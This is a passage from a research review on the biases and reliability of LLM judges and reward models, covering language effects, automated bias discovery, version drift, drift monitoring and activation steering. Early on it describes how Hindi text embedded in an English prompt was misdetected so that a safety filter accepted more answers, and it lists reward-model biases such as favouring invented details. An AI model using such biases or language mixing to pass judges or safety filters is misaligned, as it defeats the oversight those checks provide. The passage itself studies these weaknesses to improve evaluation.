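The prompted judges' average scores differed by 0.4 to 0.5 points between languages on a scale from 1 to 5. Hindi and Hebrew got the highest scores, while Italian, French and Spanish were near the bottom. Languages with less text on the web generally scored higher, with a rank correlation of −.81 between a language's share of web pages and its average score from the reward models. Two further judges showed the same pattern on two sets of questions:

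| Judge | Questions | Highest minus lowest language average | Rank correlation with share of web pages |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1 mini | Safety | 0.63 | −.58 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | Difficult chat | 0.55 | −.71 |
| Qwen3-32B | Safety | 1.28 | −.68 |
| Qwen3-32B | Difficult chat | 0.71 | −.73 |

The prompted judges received the rubric in the same language as the text, so their scores could depend on the language of the rubric as well as that of the text. But the reward models showed a similar pattern without a rubric, so the translated rubric is probably not the main cause. Translators may also have improved clumsy originals, which could explain why the English texts scored low, but not why the Hindi texts scored higher than the Italian ones.

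A reward model can rate answers more leniently in one language than in another. Pairwise tests can't reveal this bias when both answers in a pair are in the same language. On safety questions, one reward model picked the better answer in 93% of English pairs and 87% of Ukrainian pairs. But with a single cut-off score for all languages, it accepted 23% of the English answers and 67% of the Ukrainian ones. A safety filter with such a cut-off would let more harmful answers through in Ukrainian.

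A separate cut-off for each language would remove the average difference, but it requires identifying the language. Zhou and colleagues put Hindi content inside an English prompt, and a standard language detector labelled 44% of these mixed texts as English. The more lenient English cut-off then applied to them, and the acceptance rate rose from 50% to 75%.

The researchers suspect that models give higher scores when they are less certain. Answers that were less probable according to the language model underlying each reward model did tend to get higher scores. But language still predicted the scores after the researchers controlled for probability, so uncertainty is at most part of the explanation.

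### Searching for unknown biases

All of these tests require a researcher to think of the feature first. Lai, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *BIASSCOPE*, automate the search with a stronger "teacher" model, using pairs that contain a right and a wrong answer:

1. The teacher rewrites the wrong answers to appeal to a known bias, such as a preference for length.
2. The judge compares the answers and explains its choices. Where it picks the wrong answer, it then has to explain its reasoning further.
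3. The teacher reads these explanations, proposes new biases that could account for the mistakes, and merges duplicates.
4. To test each proposed bias, the teacher rewrites the wrong answers in a separate collection, JudgeBench, to appeal to it. If the judge makes more mistakes than it did with the original answers, the bias counts as confirmed and goes into the list for the next round.

After up to four rounds, the method confirmed between 14 and 48 biases per judge. One was a preference for new or unusual information. The confirmed biases raised the judges' error rates by 4.5 to 10.8 percentage points on average.

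The test for confirming a bias is weak because any increase in the error rate counts, however small. If rewriting flipped 30% of the verdicts at random, the error rate on JudgeBench's 620 pairs would typically move by about 2 points, and it would go up about half the time. The average increases are too large to be due to chance alone, although they include only the biases that passed the test. But a rewrite by a stronger model may also make a wrong answer more convincing in general. Rewrites by the same teacher, without any instruction about a bias, would be a fairer baseline than the original answers.

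Lai and colleagues checked whether the rewrites had accidentally corrected the wrong answers. The share of pairs whose two answers agreed rose only from 6.6% to 8.5%, too little to explain the effect. They also tested whether the rewritten answers won because they were longer, by cutting them to about the original length. This test used RewardBench:

| Judge's error rate | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B |
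| --- | --- | --- |
| Original answers | 24.9% | 34.7% |
| Rewritten answers | 46.4% | 54.7% |
| Rewritten answers, cut to length | 27.9% | 36.1% |

They conclude that length is not the key factor, because the error rates remain slightly above the original ones after the answers are cut. But cutting the answers removed about 90% of the increase, so length could explain most of it, although cutting may also have removed the passages that triggered the bias.

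*Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy, 2026) uses a stricter procedure to study the reward model Skywork-V2-8B. One language model looks for features that are more common in highly rewarded answers, and another proposes variations on the most promising ones. To test a feature, a model rewrites each answer twice with as few changes as possible, once with the feature and once without it. Because both versions are rewrites, the comparison avoids the baseline problem in *BIASSCOPE*.

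A feature counts as a bias if the reward model prefers the version with it and a separate judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, prefers the version without it. The researchers kept candidates that passed significance tests on data that the search hadn't used, with rewrites by three different models and a correction for the number of candidates. They then removed duplicates and features that people wouldn't find undesirable. They tested the remaining 17 on another unseen set, and 10 were significant for both the reward model and the judge.

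One of the more surprising candidates was a preference for triple spaces between words in answers to questions about political opinions. The search found it by chance, after an answer with a typo led to a series of ideas about typography. Another candidate, a preference for an invented quotation from an official, was part of a broader preference for made-up details. When the researchers added such details to answers about fictitious events, the reward rose by 2.52 points on average, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 preferred the version with the made-up details in only 15.6% of pairs.

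The stricter tests make false discoveries less likely, but the method can find only features that Claude Sonnet 4.5 dislikes. If both models overrate long or confident answers, the search will treat that bias as a legitimate preference and discard it.

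## Whether a bias belongs to the model or to the scoring setup

Every estimate of a bias comes from one setup, with its own temperature, prompt, rubric, model version and set of texts. A judge that scores 100 points too low in one setup may do so in every setup, or the bias may disappear when someone rewords the rubric. To find out, researchers change one part of the setup and measure the bias again.

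### Repeated runs

In the essay audit, temperature caused 38% to 100% of the variation between runs, but it hardly affected how harshly the judges scored. Sunkavalli had eleven judges score 125 Brazilian essays at temperature 0 and at the usual 0.7. No judge's average score differed by more than 9 points out of 1,000 between the two settings, while the mildest and harshest judges were 219 points apart.

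Averages can be stable even when individual scores are not. In *ListQA* (2026), GPT-OSS-120B scored 9,045 answers from each of three models five times at temperature 0.7. Between 86% and 90% of the answers got the same score all five times, and no model's average varied by more than 0.0017 on a scale from 0 to 1. *AgentJudgeBench* (2026) found that Qwen3-32B's average alignment score changed by at most 0.6 percentage points between temperatures of 0.3 and 1.0. The paper treats this as an upper limit on the variation between runs. But changes in opposite directions cancel in an average, so individual verdicts could have changed much more often.

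In *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026), a judge scored 30 responses five times at each of three temperatures. The standard deviation of the repeated scores rose from 0.07 at temperature 0 to 1.01 at temperature 1. At every temperature, the average scores still had a rank correlation of about 0.88 with the intended level of sycophancy. This was a fairly easy test, since the responses came from three widely separated levels of sycophancy.

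Closely matched answers are harder to judge consistently. *The Coin Flip Judge?* had two judges compare 29 pairs of good answers 50 times each. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts differed from the judge's most common verdict on that pair. The inconsistency was concentrated in a few pairs. The median rate was 4% for one judge and 6% for the other, but the maximum was 56%. The paper calls that maximum worse than a coin flip, but the judges could also declare a tie, and choosing randomly among the three verdicts would give about 67%.

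At temperature 0, the averages fell from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o mini and from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1 mini, although one pair stayed at 50%. The paper attributes the remaining changes to small numerical differences in the provider's systems. Position bias is another possible cause, because the two answers appeared in random order in the main experiment. If the order also varied at temperature 0, a judge that always chose the first answer would seem to switch its preference between the answers half the time, even with no randomness in its own output.

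A judge's errors usually recur, so repeating the scoring corrects few of them. *The Impact of LLM Self-Consistency and Reasoning Effort on Automated Scoring Accuracy* (2026) measured agreement with kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and has a maximum of 1. Models agreed with themselves across runs at .89 to .97, but with human raters at only .56 to .75.

Yang and colleagues estimated that the errors of repeated votes by one judge correlate at .66 to .97. If a judge is right 70% of the time, a majority of five independent votes would be right 84% of the time. With an error correlation of .70, the majority would be right only 71% of the time, according to the statistical model they used.

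### Two identical texts

A judge that prefers one of two identical texts must be responding to something other than the texts. Usami, Hara and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *LLM Judges Have Dark Current* by showing judges the same answer twice for each of 102 questions from RewardBench 2 and allowing ties. Two Qwen models declared a tie every time, with both a neutral and a strict rubric. With the neutral rubric, gpt-oss-120b chose a winner twice.

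A judge that chose a winner in 2.9% of such pairs would still have a 5% chance of choosing no winner in any of the 102, so a count of zero does not prove that the rate is zero.

A judge that calls every pair a tie would pass this test perfectly. Usami and colleagues therefore also checked whether the judges, given two different answers, picked the one the benchmark counts as better. Qwen2.5-32B did so 82% of the time with the neutral rubric but only 59% with the strict one. The strict rubric cut its wrong choices from 35 to 16 out of 204 but raised its ties from 1 to 67.

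The identical-text test can also miss a strong position bias. In a smaller experiment, Llama 3.1 8B declared a tie for all 40 pairs of identical, non-empty texts. It then compared 60 pairs of differently worded texts that met the same requirements, with each pair shown in both orders. It always chose a winner, and for 58 of the 60 pairs it chose the text in the same position both times. The identical-text test therefore needs to be combined with one that shows different texts in both orders.

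### Rewording the instructions

For the essay audit, Sunkavalli also paraphrased each rubric and ranked the judges from harshest to mildest under each wording. Kendall's τ, used to compare the two rankings, is the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order, so identical rankings give a τ of 1. On the Portuguese essays τ was .89, which for eleven judges means that about 3 of the 55 pairs switched order. On the English essays it was .56, or about 12 pairs, well below the .80 that Sunkavalli had required.

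On the first English set, nine of the eleven judges had average scores that differed by at most 7% of the score range, so a small change in the rubric's wording could easily reorder them. The gap between the harshest and the mildest judge was more stable, at 33% of the range with the original rubric and 26% with the paraphrase. The evidence supports large differences in severity in both languages, but not a ranking of the middle judges in English.

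Changing the structure of the rubric also had large effects. When the judges gave Brazilian essays one overall score instead of five separate ones, some judges became harsher and others milder. The largest change was roughly 140 points, or 0.79 standard deviations of the human scores. Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues (2026) likewise report in *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* that one model's judgments differ systematically between ratings from 1 to 5 and true-or-false labels.

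Seemingly harmless edits to the prompt can change which text a judge picks. *The Coin Flip Judge?* tested a second prompt that was meant to be equivalent to the first, and the majority verdict changed in 5 of 20 cases. This probably overstates the effect of wording alone, because the second prompt also added step-by-step instructions and each majority came from only 20 runs. If a judge picks one answer 55% of the time, two sets of 20 runs with the same prompt give opposite majorities about three times in ten. In *AgentJudgeBench*, the prompt format changed the alignment score by more than 5 points for one combination of judge and answering model, but the size and direction of the effect varied across combinations.

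*Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* proposes measuring such effects by scoring the same texts with several paraphrases of the prompt and estimating the variance between them. The paper simulates this for a deterministic judge whose scores depend on the prompt's wording. Repeating one prompt would give this judge a perfect reliability of 1. With three paraphrases, reliability averaged .865 over 200 simulated studies, but the middle 90% ranged from .67 to .99.

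Three paraphrases are too few because they provide only two independent differences. If wording effects are normally distributed and other noise is small, the relative standard error of the estimated variance from $n$ paraphrases is

$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{n-1}}$$

This is 100% for three paraphrases. Bringing it down to a third would take 19.

### New versions of a judge

A provider can also replace the model while the prompt, rubric and texts stay the same. Sunkavalli compared five pairs of older and newer models on the 977 Brazilian essays. A positive shift means the newer model gave higher scores.

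| Change of model | Shift in points | Correlation with humans | QWK |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 | .51 to .51 | .32 to .36 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 | .51 to .53 | .36 to .25 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 | .55 to .56 | .36 to .35 |
| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 | .47 to .50 | .18 to .33 |
| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 | .50 to .53 | .38 to .38 |

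Sunkavalli used a permutation test to check whether chance could explain the shifts. If two versions were equally severe, the difference between their scores for an essay would be as likely to be positive as negative. Sunkavalli therefore flipped the signs of these differences at random, recorded the largest average shift among the five pairs, and repeated this many times. All five real shifts were larger than 99% of the recorded values. But with so many essays, even a shift of about 10 points would probably be significant, so the sizes of the shifts are more informative than their significance.

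Before collecting the data, Sunkavalli predicted "silent drift", meaning that severity would change while agreement with humans, measured by QWK, stayed within .02. The data refuted this, as QWK changed significantly in four of the five pairs. The result for the Llama pair was inconclusive. One Llama model was 30 points above the human average and the other was 40 points below, which lowered QWK by about the same amount for both.

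But the prediction would have been nearly right for correlation, which never changed by more than .03. Someone monitoring only the correlation would have seen a slight improvement when Sonnet became 133 points harsher.

All these models ran on one hosting platform, so the platform's software could have contributed to the shifts. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) excluded updates of this kind by having three pairs of open models with fixed weights score machine learning research proposals. The table gives each shift in units of the scores' standard deviation, with positive values where the new version was more lenient. It also shows how much of the top 30% changed between versions, and how much larger that change was than when the same version scored the proposals again.

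| Change of model | Shift | Kendall's τ between versions | Turnover in the top 30% | Excess over a repeat, in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | +0.33 | .61 | 37% | 12 |
| Gemma 3 to 4 | −0.11 | .51 | 39% | 35 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2 | +0.45 | .18 | 59% | 14 |

In these results, newer judges are not always harsher. Zhang and Yang also tested whether the gap arose because the newer models knew more. They gave both versions the same facts about each proposal, which hardly reduced the gap. In a follow-up, irrelevant facts reduced it by 0.11 to 0.17 standard deviations, so the extra material in the prompt seems to matter more than its content.

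The Mistral update is the clearest case of a problem that depends on the combination of model, prompt and kind of text. The new version gave 93% of the proposals the same score. It still wrote a specific justification for each one, and the number of defects it listed separated sound proposals from flawed ones. Changing the temperature didn't help, but a paraphrased prompt raised the standard deviation of its scores from 0.31 to 0.53, which was still at least 42% below the previous version's. On 48 code-review texts, the same model easily told good from bad.

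The average shift after the Gemma update hides larger changes, because the new version was 0.80 standard deviations harsher on the weakest third of the proposals and 0.43 more lenient on the strongest third. Zhang and Yang interpret this reversal as a sign that the ranking of the proposals changed. A judge that kept the same ranking but spread its scores more widely would produce the same reversal, so the low τ and the high excess turnover are better evidence of a changed ranking.

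### Monitoring with a fixed set of texts

To detect a change in the judge's version, one can have the judge rescore a fixed set of essays. Because the essays are the same each time, their quality can't explain a change in scores.

Sunkavalli found that the difference between two versions' scores for the same essay had a standard deviation of 47 to 104 points, depending on the pair of versions. Even at 47 points, the average difference over 20 essays has a standard error of about 10.5 points, so the 19-point Opus shift is hard to detect. Detecting it reliably took about 100 essays, whereas 20 essays gave at least an 86% chance of detecting each of the other four shifts. Monitoring QWK instead was less efficient, since 20 essays gave only a 77% chance of detecting even the large Sonnet shift.

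If a school used Sonnet 4.5 to score students' essays one year and Sonnet 4.6 the next, without adjusting for the change, equally good writing would appear to have declined by 133 points. Calibrating each version on 100 human-scored essays reduced this false decline to 0.1 points on average, and in 95% of individual calibrations the remaining difference was within 13 points of zero.

When a company scores its chatbot's answers every day and the average falls, either the chatbot got worse or the judge changed. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) separates the two with a fixed set of texts that people have already scored. The judge rescores these texts at regular intervals, mixed in with the new answers. Changes in the chatbot can't affect the old texts, so if the gap between the judge's scores and the human scores changes, the judge must have changed.

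Checking this gap after every new score requires care, because each check is another chance of a false alarm. With a conventional test at the 5% level, Li got at least one false alarm in 75% of the simulated streams in which nothing had changed. Li's alternative works like a series of bets against the claim that the judge is unchanged. The stake starts at 1, and each rescored text multiplies it by

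$$1+\lambda(q_0-g_i)$$

where $q_0$ is the average gap at the start, $g_i$ the gap on the new score, both rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and $\lambda$ the size of the bet. This version bets that the judge has become harsher, and a second one bets that it has become more lenient. If nothing has changed, the multiplier averages 1, so the stake has at most a 1 in 40 chance of ever reaching 40. With an alarm at 40 for both bets, the total risk of a false alarm is at most 5%, however often one looks.

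Suppose the judge's scores drop by 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, which lowers the rescaled gap from 0.50 to 0.40. If the gap then stays constant and $\lambda=1$, each text multiplies the stake by 1.1, and the alarm sounds after 39 texts.

When Li replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash, the method attributed the change to the judge in all 60 runs. It also correctly attributed the effect of a stricter prompt in 110 of 120 runs, and in all 240 runs on a second dataset of summaries. But if the chatbot and the judge change at about the same time, the method attributes the change only to the judge, so a real decline in the chatbot can go unnoticed.

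The fixed texts also have to resemble the texts that the judge will score in use. Zhang and Yang found that Gemma 4 was 0.30 standard deviations harsher than Gemma 3 on 48 test proposals, some of them deliberately flawed, but only 0.11 harsher on a larger set of ordinary proposals, a difference that was not significant. For GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, the test proposals understated the difference. GPT-5.5 was 0.45 standard deviations harsher on the test proposals and 0.73 harsher on the ordinary ones.

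Zhang and Yang suggest spending about 200 calls on such texts before adopting a new version of the judge, and checking three things in order. If most scores have the same value, they advise against using the new judge. If the order of the texts changes more than it does between repeated runs, they advise rescoring the old texts or keeping the old judge. If only the overall level of the scores has changed, calibration is enough. They settled on the exact thresholds after seeing much of their data. In a later test, GPT-5.5 met the rule's condition for calibration, and calibrating its scores reduced disagreement about which proposals pass, from 33% to 19% on the larger set.

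### How the texts affect a reliability coefficient

A reliability coefficient is usually a ratio of real differences between texts to those differences plus error. The same judge therefore gets a higher coefficient on a varied set of texts. With the essay audit's variances between essays on the same topic and between runs, the consistency of a single run is

$$\frac{13{,}716}{13{,}716+1{,}877}=.88$$

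If the essays had varied half as much, the coefficient for an average judge with the same amount of noise would be .79, below the conventional threshold of .80.

*Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* shows an extreme case with KR-20, a coefficient for yes-or-no checklists. With $K$ items, it is

$$\text{KR-20}=\frac{K}{K-1}\left(1-\frac{\sum_j p_j(1-p_j)}{s^2}\right)$$

where $p_j$ is the share of answers that meet item $j$ and $s^2$ is the variance of the total scores. Take ten items that each appear in half of the answers, so the sum is 2.5. If the items occur independently, the totals also have a variance of 2.5, and KR-20 is zero even for a judge that never makes a mistake. If some answers are good throughout and others poor, and the variance is 5, the same perfect judge gets .56.

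The paper's simulation varied both the texts and the judge's errors. An answer's chance of including each item ranged from 10% to 90% in the most varied set and was always 50% in the least varied set.

| Chance of including an item | KR-20, no errors | KR-20, 4.72% errors | KR-20, 20% errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always 50% | .00 | .01 | .02 |
| 30% to 70% | .37 | .32 | .17 |
| 10% to 90% | .72 | .68 | .46 |

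The middle column uses the error rate of a real judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, on 180 science answers. KR-20 was .5223 for the judge's verdicts and .5231 for the correct verdicts. The two values are close partly by coincidence. If the judge had made its errors independently, KR-20 would have been about .47, but the errors often occurred together in the same answer, which looks like consistency and raises the coefficient.

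Computing the coefficient from the correct verdicts as well shows what a perfect judge would get on the same texts. Error rates describe the judge more directly. Haiku accepted 10.4% of the items missing from an answer and rejected only 0.1% of those present, so it was too lenient.

Even error rates depend on the texts, since 3 of the 13 questions accounted for 46 of Haiku's 85 errors. An overall figure can hide such differences. When Usami and colleagues tested a Qwen3.5 model with a strict rubric on 485 further questions, it chose the benchmark's preferred answer 80% of the time overall, but only 38% of the time on questions about following precise instructions.

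## What scores can show about a model's internal processing

Scores alone don't establish how a judge produced them, because quite different processes can lead to the same scores. A strong halo effect therefore doesn't establish that the model forms one opinion of an essay and turns it into five scores. Nasser made a similar inference by crediting each judge with a stable "theory of quality" because a classifier could recognise its scores.

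### The argument from correlated scores

The argument for a general impression runs as follows:

1. A judge's scores for different dimensions correlate.
2. They correlate more strongly than the real qualities of the texts explain.
3. Neither the wording of the rubric nor the scoring setup explains the excess.
4. Therefore, the model forms one general impression of each text and derives its dimension scores from it.

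Checking the first premise takes only a table of scores, and the premise is true of most judges. Checking the second requires an estimate of how strongly the qualities are actually related. Human scores provide one, but people may have a halo effect too, so edits to the texts are better evidence. When Hu and colleagues edited summaries so that they contradicted the source, GPT-3.5 gave the summaries lower scores for grammar, although the grammar was still good.

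Testing the third premise requires experiments that change the setup, such as defining the dimensions more clearly or using a separate call for each one. Separate calls roughly halved the residual correlation in Sunkavalli's test, so for those judges the argument may apply only to the remaining half.

Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion doesn't follow. The argument uses "general impression" to mean a variable inside the model that summarises a text's overall quality, is set before the scores, and affects all of them. The premises establish only that something links the scores besides the text's real qualities, the rubric and the setup. Other internal processes could also link them.

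### Three processes behind one table

Take three summaries that are equally coherent, accurate and relevant, and differ only in how polished their prose is. A judge gives them these scores:

| Summary | Prose | Coherence | Accuracy | Relevance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | Polished | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| B | Ordinary | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| C | Clumsy | 3 | 2 | 3 |

The scores correlate perfectly, although the real qualities don't vary at all. At least three processes could produce them:

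- **One impression.** The model combines everything it has read into a single estimate of quality, which is higher for polished prose. It bases every score on this estimate.
- **A sequence.** Polish affects only the coherence score. The model then sets accuracy one point below the coherence score it has just written, and relevance equal to it.
- **Separate assessments.** The model assesses each dimension independently, but each assessment gives credit for polish.

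No statistic can tell these processes apart from this table, because all three produce exactly the same numbers. Experiments can, because the processes respond differently to a change:

| Change | One impression | Sequence | Separate assessments |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Replace the coherence score in the output with a random number | Later scores stay the same | Later scores follow the number | Later scores stay the same |
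| Damage only the coherence of the text | All scores fall | All scores fall | Only coherence falls |

The second test fails if the single estimate depends only on polish. In that case, one impression differs from separate assessments only in that the model works out the polish once and uses it for all three scores, instead of working it out three times. Text edits cannot distinguish these processes, because both respond to every edit in the same way. A real judge may also combine them, for example by forming an impression and then adjusting each score towards the previous one.

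### Why a well-fitting factor model doesn't decide

A factor model with one general factor looks like a description of the first process, so a good fit may seem to support it. But the sequence can fit just as well. If four dimensions all correlate at .60, one factor with loadings of .77 reproduces the six correlations exactly. Now consider a judge without any general impression that writes its four scores in order. In standard-deviation units, each score is a weighted sum of the earlier ones plus a part of its own:

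$$\begin{aligned}X_1&=u_1\\X_2&=.60\,X_1+u_2\\X_3&=.375\,(X_1+X_2)+u_3\\X_4&=.273\,(X_1+X_2+X_3)+u_4\end{aligned}$$

The parts $u_1$ to $u_4$ are unrelated to one another, and their variances bring each score's variance to 1. The fourth score's correlation with the first is .273 × (1 + .60 + .60), or .60. The other five correlations are also .60, so the one-factor model fits this judge's scores perfectly, although no common factor exists.

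If the scores are normally distributed, more data would not help distinguish the two processes, because any given combination of scores is as likely under one as under the other. One can reproduce any set of correlations with a sequential process by regressing each score on the scores before it, so for every factor model there is a sequential process that fits at least as well.

Some personality researchers instead use a network model, which replaces the general factor with direct links between traits. Here it would show six links of .27, the correlation that remains between any two scores after adjusting for the other two. Leising and colleagues note that factor and network models both start from correlations among judgments, which can have several causes. Choosing a network model over a factor model changes how the process is described but adds no evidence about it.

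### What scores can rule out

Scores are still useful without a theory of how the model produces them. For example, a school can correct for a judge's severity whether or not the judge has a general impression.

Scores can also refute a proposed process. If one variable is all that links three scores, and affects them with strengths $a$, $b$ and $c$ between 0 and 1, their correlations are $ab$, $bc$ and $ac$. The product of the first two is $b^2ac$, which cannot exceed $ac$. This gives the condition

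$$r_{13}\ge r_{12}\,r_{23}$$

Suppose coherence scores correlate at .80 with both accuracy and relevance scores. If a single impression were the only reason the three scores correlate, accuracy and relevance would have to correlate at .64 or higher. If they correlate at only .40 in a large sample, a single impression cannot fully explain the correlations, although it could still contribute to them.

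Contreras applied this condition to three measurements of how responsive 25 language models are to users. The models' descriptions of themselves correlated at .53 with ratings by model judges, and those ratings correlated at .59 with human ratings. If a single factor linked all three measurements, the self-descriptions should correlate with the human ratings at .3 or more. The observed correlation was .18, but the 95% interval for its difference from that minimum ran from −.36 to +.07, so 25 models are too few to reject a single factor. Essay scoring suits this test better because hundreds of texts are usually available.

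### Token probabilities

The probabilities that a judge assigns to the possible scores contain more information than the score that the software picks. A judge might give one text a 60% chance of a 4 and a 40% chance of a 5, and another text a 60% chance of a 4 and a 40% chance of a 3. At temperature 0, both get a 4. The probability-weighted average is 4.4 for the first text and 3.6 for the second.

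Access to a judge model's output probabilities makes it easier to test whether one score affects the next. A researcher can insert each possible coherence score into the judge's output and read the probability of each accuracy score. Even a small effect would show up, because this avoids the noise of repeated sampling. But the researcher cannot tell from the probabilities whether the judge formed a general impression or made separate assessments that share a bias, since the probabilities are only the end result of the model's processing.

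A model's ratings may leave out information that the model has. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) reports that probability-weighted ratings were among the best at matching human or GPT-4 ratings, with average correlations near .6 for strong models. But for some judges, including Qwen3 14B in one setting, the probabilities were poorly calibrated. Internal measurements of those models recovered useful information about quality that the probabilities did not provide.

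### Do the stated reasons determine the score?

Many judges write a justification that may not be a direct account of how they reached the score, even though it looks like one. The justification could have caused the score only if the judge wrote it first, and even then the causal link needs testing.

Li and Chaturvedi print an analysis in which Llama 3.3 70B, asked about a summary's relevance, wrote that the summary "lacks a clear narrative flow", which is a matter of coherence. Few scores changed when their DimCheck method deleted such remarks, so the remarks evidently made little difference to the scores, even though they seem to show a halo effect.

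Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, changed irrelevant information and observed both the verdict and the reasons. Their collection has 1,000 summaries. For each source document, a judge ranked two of them and explained its choice. One came from a language model and the other from a traditional program that selects sentences from the source. The judge saw the same pair under several conditions:

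- without labels
- with correct labels saying which kind of system wrote each summary
- with those labels swapped
- with credible-looking badges that contain no information
- with swapped labels first and the correct ones afterwards

A judge is *cue-invariant* if its verdicts and explanations both stay the same when cues such as labels change. To study the explanations separately, Tapwal and colleagues also looked at pairs that received the same verdict with swapped labels as without labels. They converted each explanation into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. They measured how far the embedding had moved and whether it was closer to the embedding of a description of the outcome the false labels favoured. They report substantial effects of the labels and badges, and call these effects rationalisation.

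If false labels change a model's stated reasons but not its verdict, the reasons are poor evidence of what determined the verdict. But measuring the distance between explanations can exaggerate this problem. Wording varies from run to run, so the distance between explanations with and without labels needs to be compared with the distance between two runs without labels. An explanation may also become more similar to a label's description just because it repeats words from the label. And several good reasons may support the same verdict, so a model may mention different ones each time.

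Cue invariance is also weaker than faithfulness, which requires the stated reasons to be the ones that affected the verdict. A judge that always prefers the longer summary and always praises its accuracy would pass every label test, even though its explanations are false. Tapwal and colleagues start by formally defining an explanation as faithful if it doesn't change the probability of any verdict once the relevant features of the texts are known. But if the same texts always lead to the same verdict, nothing can change its probability, so any explanation, including a false one, meets the definition.

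Tapwal and colleagues propose a remedy called Proof-Before-Preference, which has three steps. The judge first writes notes on each criterion, with quotations from the source, and may not edit them later. It then scores each criterion from the notes alone, and finally combines the scores into a ranking. They report that this made judges markedly less sensitive to the labels.

The procedure could make the score depend on the written reasons, provided that the scoring step receives only the notes. If the summaries remain in the conversation, the model can still react to them directly, even if instructed not to. A label can also influence which weaknesses the judge writes down. One could test whether the notes affect the score by changing "no factual errors" to "two factual errors" in a finished set and checking whether the accuracy score falls.

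### Reading a judge's activations

As a language model processes a text, each of its layers represents every token as a list of several thousand numbers, called activations. Anyone who runs an open model can record them. A probe is a simple statistical model that predicts something from these numbers, such as the score a person would give the text.

*Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) uses probes on activations recorded before the verdict to predict position bias, that is, whether a judge will change its preference when two answers swap places. The probes worked for all four judges in the study, and probes developed on one collection of answers also worked on a second. The paper describes this as evidence of a "predictive signal but not causal use". For example, a probe might detect that the two answers are very similar, which makes a flip more likely, even if the judge's later layers never use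 that information.

*Opening LLM Judges* (2026) examines whether a judge that gives a wrong verdict lacks the necessary information or has it internally but fails to use it. Verdicts read from the judge's activations were often better than the ones it gave. They were no better on two benchmarks where the judge scored one answer at a time against a rubric. In that setup, position and differences in length cannot influence a comparison, because the judge sees only one answer. These results suggest, though from only two benchmarks, that unused information may matter less for rubric scores than for pairwise choices.

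Probes can show that information is present in a model's activations. To find out whether that information affects the score, one has to change the activations and let the model continue.

### Inside the Unfair Judge

Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Inside the Unfair Judge*, did this for several known biases. They collected answers to 4,500 questions from nine benchmarks and made 14 altered versions of each answer, with a favourable and an unfavourable version for each of seven cues:

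| Cue | Unfavourable version | Change in Llama 3.1 8B's score | Change with the favourable version |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bandwagon | Most reviewers disliked the answer | −1.56 | −0.46 |
| Diversity | The author is an extremist | −0.94 | −0.19 |
| Authority | The claims have no sources | −0.79 | +0.02 |
| Verbosity | Shorter wording | −0.60 | +0.16 |
| Refinement | Nobody has reviewed this AI output | −0.57 | +0.77 |
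| Prestige | GPT-2 wrote the answer | −0.38 | +0.01 |
| Sentiment | Emotional wording | −0.07 | +0.17 |

All seven judges in the study changed their scores much more in response to unfavourable cues than to favourable ones. On a scale from 1 to 10, unfavourable cues lowered scores by an average of 0.36 points for GPT-4.1 and 0.94 for Qwen3 14B, with the other five judges in between. One favourable cue, a note that most reviewers liked an answer, also lowered Llama's scores.

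Xu and colleagues treat these reactions as bias because the cues don't change the content. Human annotators rated the original and altered answers as practically equal in every version they checked. However, the annotators compared the two versions directly and could see that the content was the same, while a judge saw only one version. If most reviewers really had found an answer unhelpful, that would be some evidence that the answer was bad. The printed prompts also have a place for the answer but none for the question. If the judges didn't see the question, they had less information for judging the answer and more reason to rely on the cues.

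Xu and colleagues analyzed the activations of Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 14B and Gemma 3 12B, with most results from Llama. They recorded the activations at the last token before the score, then subtracted the original answer's activations from the altered answer's. For each type of cue, five directions accounted for 83% to 89% of the variation in these differences in one of Llama's later layers.

A classifier could tell altered answers from original ones almost perfectly using the judge's activations. This result is weak evidence about bias, because most alterations add visible words and a language model represents the words it reads. Xu and colleagues treat it only as a sanity check, since the classifier succeeds even when the judge's score doesn't change.

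### What the interventions changed

The more important experiment used steering, which means adding a fixed vector to the activations in one layer:

$$h'=h+\alpha v$$

Here $h$ is the original list of activations, $v$ is the direction for a cue, and $\alpha$ is the strength of the change. Xu and colleagues added the direction to the activations for original answers to imitate a bias, and subtracted it from those for altered answers to remove one. For each cue, they searched for the strength that changed the scores most while keeping the output valid and changing the order of the answers no more than putting the cue in the text did.

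The table gives the distance between Llama's scores before and after each intervention. If all scores move in the same direction, this distance equals the average change in points.

| Unfavourable cue | Steering with its own direction | Putting the cue in the text | Steering with another cue's direction | Steering in a random direction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bandwagon | 3.43 | 1.66 | 1.38 | 0.31 |
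| Diversity | 2.65 | 1.45 | 1.04 | 0.28 |
| Authority | 1.62 | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.21 |
| Refinement | 1.13 | 0.59 | 0.51 | 0.18 |

A random change of the same size had little effect, so the scores don't fall just because something disturbs the activations. Subtracting the directions for bandwagon, authority and refinement removed 52% to 62% of the distance between the altered and original scores. On answers that Xu and colleagues hadn't used to find the directions, it removed 45% to 54%. Asking a model to rewrite the altered answers neutrally removed only 9% to 15%.

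These results establish that changing Llama's activations along the directions changes its scores, but the cues may normally lower scores in some other way. Xu and colleagues claim only "interventional sufficiency" and leave open whether the directions are the judge's natural pathway.

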